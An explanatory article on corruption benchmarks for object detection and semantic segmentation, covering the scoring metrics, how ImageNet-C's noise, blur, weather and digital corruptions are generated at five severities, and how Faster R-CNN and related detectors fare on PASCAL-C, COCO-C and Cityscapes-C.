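# Corruption benchmarks for object detection and semantic segmentation

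## What it means to corrupt a test set

A corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy a computer-vision model loses when image quality drops. Researchers use a program to add *corruptions*, such as noise, blur, snow or fog, to an existing dataset's test images, keep the labels that people drew for the clean originals, and score the model again. Most of these benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced for image classification, the task of naming the object in a picture. Detection and segmentation are harder because the model must also locate what it names, and they need their own scores.

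### Three tasks and their scores

A photograph taken through a windscreen shows a road, buildings, sky, a parked car, and three pedestrians standing close together at the kerb. An *object detector* returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence value. A good one returns three boxes for the pedestrians and one for the car. *Semantic segmentation* gives every pixel a class, so the road, buildings and sky get labels too, but the three pedestrians merge into one patch of "person" pixels. *Instance segmentation* outlines each pedestrian separately. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses the same example of three people to distinguish semantic from instance segmentation.

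All three tasks are scored using *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the truth divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels, the union is 24,000, and the IoU is 0.67. In the PASCAL VOC competition, described in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, a box needs an IoU above 0.5 to count as correct, so this one passes. Five boxes on one car count as one correct detection and four false ones.

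A detector outputs a ranked list of boxes, and *average precision* (AP) scores the whole ranking. The procedure in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) starts with the most confident box and, at each step down the list, computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes.

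| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The next step fills the dips in the curve by replacing each precision with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and 0.75 for recalls between 0.5 and 0.75. Beyond that it is zero, since the detector never finds the fourth car. The AP for cars is the area under the curve, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If fog hides the third car from the detector, the fourth box disappears and AP falls to 0.50. Averaging AP over classes gives the figure for the dataset. The curve uses precision and recall because, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out, detection has no true negatives to count, which rules out the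 ROC curve common in classification.

Two conventions for AP are in use, and their scores are not comparable. PASCAL VOC uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5 (written AP50). COCO, a larger dataset, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted pedestrian box above counts as correct at the four thresholds up to 0.65 and as false at the other six. A corruption that makes a detector's boxes less precise, but still lets it find objects, will therefore lower COCO's score more than it lowers AP50.

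AP can also stay the same when degraded images lower a detector's confidence. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) observes that AP depends only on the order of the boxes, not on their confidence values. If noise halved every confidence in the table, AP would stay at 0.69. But a deployed system usually shows only boxes above a fixed threshold, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would go from showing four boxes to none.

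For semantic segmentation the unit is the pixel. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, define the score of a class as

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, FP those it wrongly gives to it, and FN those of the class that it misses, all summed over the whole test set. *Mean IoU* (mIoU) is the average over classes. Take 1,000 pixels: 700 of road, 200 of car and 100 of person. A model calls 10 road pixels "car", 20 car pixels "road" and 50 person pixels "road", and gets the rest right.

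- Road: 690 / (690 + 70 + 10) = 0.90
- Car: 180 / (180 + 10 + 20) = 0.86
- Person: 50 / (50 + 0 + 50) = 0.50

The mIoU is 0.75, although 92% of the pixels are right, because small classes weigh as much as large ones. Within a class, however, large objects count for more, as Cordts and colleagues warn. A pedestrian close to the camera covers many more pixels than one far down the street, so a model can miss the distant one while barely lowering its score.

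### The datasets

PASCAL VOC began as an annual competition and has 20 everyday classes, such as aeroplanes and sofas. Its 2012 training and validation data has 11,540 images with bounding boxes and 2,913 with pixel labels.

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced COCO, a dataset of 328,000 images of everyday scenes in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects. The images average 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL.

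Cityscapes consists of street images taken from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German. Of its 5,000 finely labelled images, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Models are scored on 19 classes. The team deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow because they believed such conditions need specialized techniques and datasets.

ADE20K has about 25,000 images of indoor and outdoor scenes, and its main benchmark uses 150 classes, including walls, floors and sky. A single expert labelled the whole dataset.

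### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is the standard dataset for classification, with 1,000 classes in the version used here. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to its validation images at five *severity levels* each, producing 75 degraded copies of the set. They added one more corruption per group for researchers to use while adjusting a model.

| Group | Test corruptions | For validation |
|---|---|---|
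| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | saturate |

At its lowest severity, a corruption may be hardly noticeable to a viewer, while at its highest it may leave little of the object. Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption from image to image, so that no two pictures get the same fog cloud. *Corruption Benchmarking*, the manual page for running the same 15 corruptions in the widely used detection toolbox MMDetection, warns that results may differ slightly between runs because of this randomness.

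Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would mix them without adjustment. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. For a classifier $f$, a corruption $c$ and severities $s$, with $E$ the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, the *corruption error* is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

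and the *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. The choice of AlexNet is arbitrary; any reference model would do, provided everyone uses the same one and the same error rates for it. That proviso has some bite, since *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) records that research groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. It also gives the plain average error next to the mCE.

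A model can get a good mCE merely by being a better classifier on any image, clean or not. To isolate the loss, the second measure subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the *relative mCE*. An example shows how far apart the two can be. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, and ResNet-50, a later and much better network, 23.9%. Suppose that under some corruption their errors, averaged over severities, rise to 80% and 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, which looks like a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5 = 99%: it has lost as many points as AlexNet did. The published figures for ResNet-50 have this shape, with an mCE of 76.7%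 and a relative mCE of 105.0%. (The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but 105% only makes sense if the clean error comes off at every severity.)

Neither measure is reliable on its own. A classifier that is wrong on every clean image cannot do worse on corrupted ones, so it gets a perfect relative mCE of zero. Any score that compares a model with its own clean performance has the same flaw, including those for detection and segmentation.

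### The rule on unseen corruptions

Models in the comparison should not have trained on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol allows training on ordinary ImageNet images and any other data, with standard augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, or even with other distortions such as uniform noise. It excludes the 15 test corruptions, and researchers who do train on them should say so clearly. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) kept this rule in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, where they applied the 15 corruptions at five severities to PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes.

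The rule matters because the 15 corruptions stand in for degradations that the model has not seen, since nobody can list in advance every condition that a car's camera will meet. A network that trains on synthetic snow may do very well on synthetic snow, but its score then measures how well it learned the program that generates the snow. Earlier experiments gave good reason to expect little improvement on other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to cope with other blurs, and Geirhos and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on specific corruptions did not generalize.

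"Unseen" is a matter of degree, though. Uniform noise is allowed in training and closely resembles the Gaussian noise in the test. Gaussian blur, which researchers may use for tuning, is similar to defocus blur. The photographs in PASCAL VOC and COCO come largely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so a model trained on them has almost certainly been exposed to JPEG compression, though seldom at severity 5.

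Corruptions also differ from *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to make one particular model fail. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy of a model $f$ over corruptions $c$ that do not depend on the model, $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$ for images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial robustness is the model's accuracy under the worst change $\delta$ whose size is below a small limit $b$, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$.

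### What the method gains and what it assumes

The most obvious benefit of corrupting an existing test set is that it saves labelling work. Each finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half to label on average, including quality control. Applying fifteen corruptions at five severities to the 500 validation images produces 37,500 labelled test images. Labelling that many new photographs at the same rate would take over 56,000 hours. For COCO, Lin and colleagues report that outlining a thousand objects took more than 22 worker hours.

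Corrupting a test set also makes it easier to tell what changed the score. Cordts and colleagues found that a segmentation network scored 3.8 points higher on Cityscapes images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected the softer light of cloudy autumn days, and a gain of 4.5 points on images from cold days fitted that idea. But those images also show different streets and traffic, so the effect of the light remained an inference. When a program fogs an image, the street and traffic stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the fog. Mistakes in the labels also matter less. When the ADE20K annotator relabelled 61 images after six months, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same class as before, but any label errors are the same for the clean image and the corrupted one.

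The original labels fit some corruptions better than others. Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions of an image. This does not affect a whole-image label such as "frog", but it can move a pedestrian's edge away from the annotated outline, and a segmentation model then loses points for tracing the visible edge. Strong snow or fog may completely hide a distant car that the labels still include.

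The larger assumption is that the synthetic degradation resembles one that matters. This can mean that synthetic fog is close enough to real fog for the drop in performance on one to predict the drop on the other. It can also mean, more loosely, that a model which withstands 15 varied corruptions will withstand a sixteenth. Hendrycks and Dietterich rely on the looser version, arguing that progress on the benchmark should indicate general robustness because the corruptions are diverse and numerous. Their definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, and all five severities equally. Impulse noise from bit errors therefore counts for as much as a change in daylight. Those weights are surely wrong for a camera on a car, and changing them can reverse the ranking of two models.

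## How noise, blur, snow and fog are added to an image

Each common corruption is a short function that takes an image and a severity from 1 to 5 and returns a degraded image of the same size. The severity selects one entry from a list of five settings. The values below are for images more than 64 pixels wide and come from YAMLE, a Python library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues, 2021) describes the severity-3 settings for many of the same corruptions in words, and these match the code except for defocus blur.

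A digital colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Most of the corruption functions first divide these numbers by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full intensity.

### Noise

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a picture taken in low light. For every colour value $x$, the function draws a random number $z$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, scales it by $\sigma$, adds it, and clips the result to the permitted range:

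$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z,\; 0,\; 1).$$

$\sigma$ rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5, or from 20.4 to 96.9 on the scale from 0 to 255. The four pixel values below use the same random draws at both severities. They are rounded because the detection version of the functions returns whole numbers, according to the documentation of the image library imgaug.

| Original value | Draw $z$ | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
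|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.8 | 14 | 0 (clipped from −48) |
| 100 | +1.0 | 120 | 197 |
| 200 | −1.2 | 176 | 84 |
| 240 | +0.6 | 252 | 255 (clipped from 298) |

At severity 1 the four pixels keep their order from dark to light, but at severity 5 the pixel that started at 100 is more than twice as bright as the one that started at 200. Strong Gaussian noise also reduces contrast as well as adding grain, because clipping raises the average of dark areas and lowers the average of bright ones. At severity 5, about 38% of the values in a dark area at 30 are clipped to zero, which raises the area's average to about 55. The average of a bright area at 240 falls to about 209.

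Shot noise comes from the fact that light arrives in discrete photons. The function treats $x$ as a brightness, draws a photon count from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$, and divides by $c$:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(cx)}{c},\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

The setting $c$ is the average number of photons that a fully bright value receives, and it falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. At severity 5, each value can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 after clipping, so a smooth sky breaks up into coarse coloured speckles. Black areas stay black because they receive no photons, whereas Gaussian noise is as strong in shadows as in highlights.

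Impulse noise sets randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 1. The function chooses red, green and blue values separately, which produces coloured dots. At severity 5 it replaces 27% of the values, so about 61% of pixels have at least one replaced value ($1 - 0.73^3$). Speckle noise, the validation corruption in this group, multiplies a random number by the pixel's value and adds the product to that value, so bright areas get more noise than dark ones.

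| Noise | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot | photons at full brightness $c$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse | share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Speckle (validation) | standard deviation relative to $x$ | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

### Blur

Most blurs replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The small grid of weights is the *kernel*, and its shape determines the kind of blur. If $k(q)$ is the weight at offset $q$ from the pixel $p$, then

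$$x'(p) = \sum_q k(q)\, x(p+q), \qquad \sum_q k(q) = 1.$$

For defocus blur the kernel is a disc of equal weights, since a lens that is out of focus spreads a point of light into a disc. Its radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels, so each output pixel averages about 29 pixels at severity 1 and about 317 at severity 5. (Altındiş and colleagues describe this corruption as a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter. In the code that filter only softens the rim of the disc, and anyone who used it alone would get a far weaker blur.)

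Gaussian blur, the validation corruption, gives the most weight to the centre pixel and less to pixels further out. Motion blur averages pixels along a line at a random angle within 45 degrees of the horizontal, as if the camera had moved during the exposure.

For frosted glass blur, the function blurs the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen one nearby, and blurs the image again. The swaps reach up to 4 pixels at severity 5. They leave large shapes in place but make edges ragged.

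Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene. The function enlarges the image by a series of factors, crops each copy back to the original size, and averages the copies with the original. The middle of the image stays fairly sharp while the edges smear outwards.

| Blur | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | radius of disc (pixels) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
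| Glass | blur $\sigma$ (pixels) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Glass | furthest swap (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Glass | rounds of swapping | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Motion | kernel radius; $\sigma$ along the line | 10; 3 | 15; 5 | 15; 8 | 15; 12 | 20; 15 |
| Zoom | largest enlargement, approximately | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian (validation) | $\sigma$ (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

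### Snow, frost and fog

Synthetic snow starts out as noise. The function

1. draws a random brightness for every pixel of an empty layer;
2. enlarges the layer, so that single specks become blobs;
3. sets everything below a threshold to zero, which leaves isolated flakes;
4. applies motion blur to the flakes in a roughly vertical direction, so that they look as if they are falling;
5. makes the photograph itself paler;
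6. adds the flakes to it, together with a copy of the layer turned upside down, and clips the result.

Much of the effect comes from the paling in step 5, which mixes the image with a whitened grey version of itself, $x' = wx + (1-w)\max(x,\ 1.5g + 0.5)$, where $g$ is the grey value of the pixel and $w$ is the share of the original. At severity 5, $w$ is 0.55, so before any flakes are added, a mid-grey pixel rises from 128 to about 214 and a black one from 0 to 57. A detector that fails on this corruption may therefore be failing because of the washed-out colours as much as the flakes.

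Six snow settings change between severities, and not all in the same direction. For example, the flakes are largest at severity 4 and smallest at severity 2. All flakes in one image are about the same size, whereas in a real snowfall flakes near the camera look much larger than distant ones.

Frost is simpler, since the function draws nothing. It takes a photograph of ice crystals, cuts out a random piece of the right size, and adds it to a dimmed copy of the image:

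$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(a x + b\, x_{\text{frost}},\; 0,\; 1).$$

YAMLE's version lists six frost pictures but chooses randomly from only the first five. At severity 5, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.75, so the ice has more weight than the scene. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend this corruption to represent ice on a lens or window. A flat overlay is reasonable for that, except that it lacks the blur of an object so close to the lens.

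Hendrycks and Dietterich generate fog as a random haze, using the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method for drawing clouds and terrain. It starts with a coarse grid of points. It sets the centre of each square to the average of the four corners plus a random amount, does the same for the midpoints of the sides, halves the spacing, and repeats until every pixel has a value. The random amounts shrink each round, and the rate determines the texture. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Plasma Fractal Notes*, random amounts proportional to the spacing give a natural-looking image, while amounts of constant size give noise at every scale. In the ImageNet-C code, the amounts fall to a quarter at each halving at severities 1 and 2, which makes broad, smooth clouds. At severity 5 they fall only to about half, nearly in proportion to the spacing, which adds finer wisps.

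The program rescales the finished haze $F$ to values between 0 and 1 and mixes it into the image:

$$x' = \frac{m}{m+c}\,(x + cF),$$

where $m$ is the brightest value in the image, usually close to 1, and $c$ the thickness of the fog. Where the haze is even, the difference between two neighbouring pixels shrinks by the factor $m/(m+c)$. With $m = 1$, fog leaves 40% of the original contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5.

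| Weather | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | average of the noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Snow | enlargement of flakes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Snow | threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Snow | motion blur: radius; $\sigma$ | 10; 4 | 12; 4 | 12; 8 | 12; 8 | 12; 12 |
| Snow | share of original $w$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Frost | image weight $a$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
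| Frost | frost weight $b$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Fog | thickness $c$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog | decay per halving (squared in effect) | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The fog formula does not include distance. Real fog hides a car 200 metres away and barely affects one at 10 metres, because light from the distant car passes through more of it. The diamond-square haze depends only on position in the image, so a thick patch may cover the nearest car while the horizon stays visible. This may not matter much for classifying a single object, but in a street scene it changes which objects disappear. Simulations that use scene depth were a response to this problem.

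### Brightness, contrast and digital corruptions

Brightness belongs to the weather group because it varies with daylight. The function converts the image to hue, saturation and value, where value is the brightness, and adds a constant of 0.1 to 0.5 to the value. None of the 15 corruptions is designed to darken an image, so the benchmark doesn't simulate dusk or night, although low light is the usual cause of the noise it includes.

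The contrast function likewise works in one direction only. It pulls every value towards the average $\mu$ of its colour channel over the whole image:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(\mu + c\,(x - \mu),\; 0,\; 1).$$

At severity 5, $c$ is 0.05, so a range of 255 brightness steps shrinks to about 13. Part of this loss is permanent because the program rounds the results to whole numbers. If it kept the exact decimals, a model could in principle undo the change by stretching the range again.

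Pixelation shrinks the image by averaging pixels, then enlarges it again without smoothing. At severity 5, it shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, so one colour replaces each block of 16 pixels. JPEG compression saves the image at a low quality setting and reopens it, which produces blocky artefacts. ImageNet-C also stores all its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even its noise images are slightly compressed.

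Elastic transformation moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It first tilts, stretches or shifts the whole image slightly by moving three reference points at random. It then draws a random horizontal and vertical displacement for every pixel, smooths these displacements with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ so that neighbouring pixels move together, and multiplies them by a strength $\alpha$.

Its five severity levels are hard to read as a single scale. On a 224-pixel image, the reference points move by up to 22 pixels in each direction at severity 1 and up to 45 at severity 2, but by less than 5 from severity 3 onwards. The low levels therefore shift whole objects, while the high levels distort their outlines by a pixel or two. This ordering is odd for detection because the labelled boxes do not move with the objects.

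Saturation, a validation corruption, changes direction halfway. Severities 1 and 2 drain most of the colour, and severities 3 to 5 exaggerate it.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | share kept $c$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Elastic, at 224 pixels | $\alpha$; $\sigma$ | 448; 157 | 448; 18 | 11; 2.2 | 16; 2.2 | 27; 2.2 |
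| Pixelation | share of width and height kept | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| JPEG | quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Saturation (validation) | factor; amount added | 0.3; 0 | 0.1; 0 | 2; 0 | 5; 0.1 | 20; 0.2 |

### Spatter and the missing rain

The 15 test corruptions do not include rain or reflections, such as those on a wet road or the inside of a windscreen. The closest corruption to rain is spatter, the weather corruption for validation, which represents water or mud on the lens.

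The spatter algorithm resembles the one for snow. It draws random noise, blurs it into blobs, and removes everything below a threshold. At severities 1 to 3, it treats the remaining blobs as water. It finds their edges, shades them to look raised, and adds them to the image in pale turquoise. At severities 4 and 5, it covers the scene with brown mud instead, so the step from 3 to 4 changes the substance as well as the strength of the corruption. A real drop on a lens bends light and shows a small distorted picture of the scene behind it, but the algorithm does not simulate this. It does not add streaks of falling rain either.

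The standard 15 corruptions do not include spatter. Altındiş and colleagues include spatter, speckle noise and Gaussian blur in their tests but leave out glass blur, zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation, so their averages measure something different from averages over the standard 15, despite the similar names. Kamann and Rother's segmentation benchmark adds further camera noise, lens blur and lens distortion.

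Benchmarks normally apply these functions one at a time, although noise, blur and snow occur together in images taken in a snowstorm at dusk. Altındiş and colleagues also tested combinations, applying one corruption from each of the four groups to every image. They used severity 1 because the combined corruptions made the images unrecognizable at severity 3.

### From small crops to whole street scenes

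The original functions were written for classification. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a listing in the main public index of Python software, specifies an input of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. Detection images are larger and rarely square, so Michaelis and colleagues modified the functions and released them as the imagecorruptions library. According to PyPI's *imagecorruptions* page, the library accepts greyscale images and any image size or shape. For users who insist on training with the 15 corruptions, the page recommends testing on the four validation corruptions instead.

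Adapting the fog code to larger images took some work. The original code cuts a 224 × 224 piece out of the haze, in a line that survives as a comment in a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The diamond-square algorithm needs a square map whose side is a power of two, so a 256 × 256 map is enough for that crop, but a Cityscapes frame of 2048 × 1024 pixels needs a 2048 × 2048 map. Frost has a similar problem, because the crop fails if the test image is larger than the ice photograph. YAMLE includes frost settings for large images, but its function stops with an error for any image wider than 64 pixels.

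Michaelis and colleagues also replaced the motion blur to make the library easier to install. The original relied on Wand, a Python interface to a separate image-processing program. According to the MMDetection manual, the replacement also affected snow, because the flakes go through the same blur. Scores for those two corruptions therefore come from slightly different images than in ImageNet-C.

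These changes concern image size and shape and the library's software requirements. Neither page mentions stronger settings for larger images. That matters most for blur, because a kernel with a fixed width in pixels covers a much smaller share of a large image. The table compares the width of the defocus disc with the widths of an ImageNet crop, a typical 640-pixel COCO photograph, and a Cityscapes frame.

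| Severity | Width of disc | Share of 224 pixels | Share of 640 pixels | Share of 2048 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 pixels | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 pixels | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 13 pixels | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 17 pixels | 7.6% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 21 pixels | 9.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

Relative to image size, the strongest defocus blur on Cityscapes is a third as wide as the weakest on ImageNet. Matching ImageNet's severity 5 on Cityscapes would require a blur disc with a radius of about 91 pixels.

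The settings for smaller images suggest that the blur was meant to scale with image width. In YAMLE's code, Gaussian blur at severity 5 has a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel for images 32 pixels wide (3.1% of the width), 1.5 for 64 (2.3%) and 6 for anything larger (2.7% at 224 pixels). On a Cityscapes frame, 2.7% of the width would be a $\sigma$ of about 55 pixels, but the code still uses 6.

Blur can still harm recognition on Cityscapes, because its effect depends on the width of the blur compared with the object, and a street scene contains objects of very different sizes. Under a 21-pixel blur, a nearby car 400 pixels wide remains easy to recognize, but a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide blends into the background. In an ImageNet crop, one object often fills much of the picture, so the same blur affects most test images in roughly the same way.

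Zoom blur scales with the image because its enlargement factors are ratios. At severity 5, it blends a point on the left edge of a 224-pixel crop with detail from up to 26 pixels nearer the centre, and on a Cityscapes frame from up to 236 pixels. The largest fog clouds also grow with the frame. Pixelation produces blocks about 4 pixels wide at severity 5 whatever the image size, so it behaves like a fixed kernel. Brightness and contrast do not depend on image size.

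Resizing the image after it is corrupted changes the strength again. If a detector halves the width and height of each frame by averaging blocks of four pixels, it also halves the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, because the four noise values are independent. Noise of severity 5 then drops from 0.38 to about 0.19 (ignoring clipping), almost the 0.18 of severity 3. The defocus disc shrinks from 21 pixels to about 10, but the objects in the picture shrink by the same factor, so the blur is just as wide relative to them.

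## Object detectors on PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues at the University of Tübingen built the first benchmark to test object detectors on the full set of ImageNet-C corruptions. They corrupted images from three datasets to create PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. PASCAL-C uses the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, COCO-C uses the COCO 2017 validation set, and Cityscapes-C uses the Cityscapes validation set. There are 15 corruptions at five severity levels, so a full test runs a detector on 75 corrupted copies of a dataset as well as the clean one.

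### Mean and relative performance under corruption

Each degraded copy gives one score, $P_{c,s}$, for corruption $c$ at severity $s$. On PASCAL VOC this is AP50, and on COCO and Cityscapes it is COCO's stricter AP. The *mean performance under corruption* (mPC) is the plain average of the 75 scores, and the *relative performance under corruption* (rPC) divides that average by the clean score:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

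Unlike the mCE for classification, neither score needs a reference model such as AlexNet, so a point of AP counts the same under every corruption. If a detector scores 30 under fog and 4 under impulse noise, raising the fog score to 34 improves mPC exactly as much as doubling the noise score to 8.

Researchers who submit a result must report the clean score, mPC and rPC, but mPC decides the ranking because a detector's rPC can rise even as it gets worse on both clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues trained one detector only on stylized images, in which the texture of a painting replaces the original texture. Its rPC on COCO is 65.6%, compared with 50.2% after normal training, but its mPC is lower, 14.1 against 18.2, because its clean score fell to 21.5.

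Ranking by mPC also has a drawback, since any stronger detector moves up the list. On the *Robust Detection Benchmark* homepage, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues therefore urge entrants to use the same backbone, a ResNet-50. As of May 2024, the leaderboard held only the team's own entries, which were a baseline and a version trained with stylized images for each dataset. The homepage lists AP50 as the metric for COCO and Cityscapes, but its scores are taken from the paper, which uses the stricter AP.

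### Losses on the three datasets

The main test model was Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2015. Its backbone turns the image into features, and a small network proposes regions that may contain an object. A head then uses each region's features to classify it and adjust its box. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN scored as follows.

| Dataset | Measure | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
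| PASCAL VOC | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Michaelis and colleagues put the good result on PASCAL VOC down to its rather simple images. The more lenient AP50 probably helps too.

COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure, and the clean scores are almost equal, so neither is likely to explain the gap between 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. The paper suggests that the many small objects in Cityscapes are the cause. This is consistent with the blurs having a fixed width, which affects small objects most. But Cityscapes also has only 2,975 training images, against about 115,000 for COCO, and training on so few images may itself make a detector more fragile. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, though scores by object size would help to do so.

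Corruption reduced accuracy about as much for instance segmentation as for box detection. Mask R-CNN, which adds a branch for pixel masks to Faster R-CNN, kept 49.1% of its mask AP on COCO (34.2 to 16.8) and 30.5% on Cityscapes (32.7 to 10.0).

### Backbones and heads

On COCO, Michaelis and colleagues compared various pretrained detectors from the MMDetection toolbox. Their backbones include ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which have 50 and 101 layers, and ResNeXt-101, which splits each block into 32 or 64 parallel paths. Some backbones use *deformable convolutions* in their later stages. These let a filter shift its sampling points to follow an object's shape.

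The detectors also differ in their heads. RetinaNet predicts boxes directly across the whole image, without a proposal step. Cascade R-CNN uses several heads in sequence, each starting from the previous head's boxes and trained with a stricter overlap threshold. Cascade Mask R-CNN also predicts masks. The last column below is the clean score minus mPC.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | Points lost |
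|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2% | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32 paths | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5% | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64 paths | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% | 17.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56.1% | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, deformable | 43.4 | 26.7 | 61.6% | 16.7 |
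| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% | 17.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1% | 18.6 |
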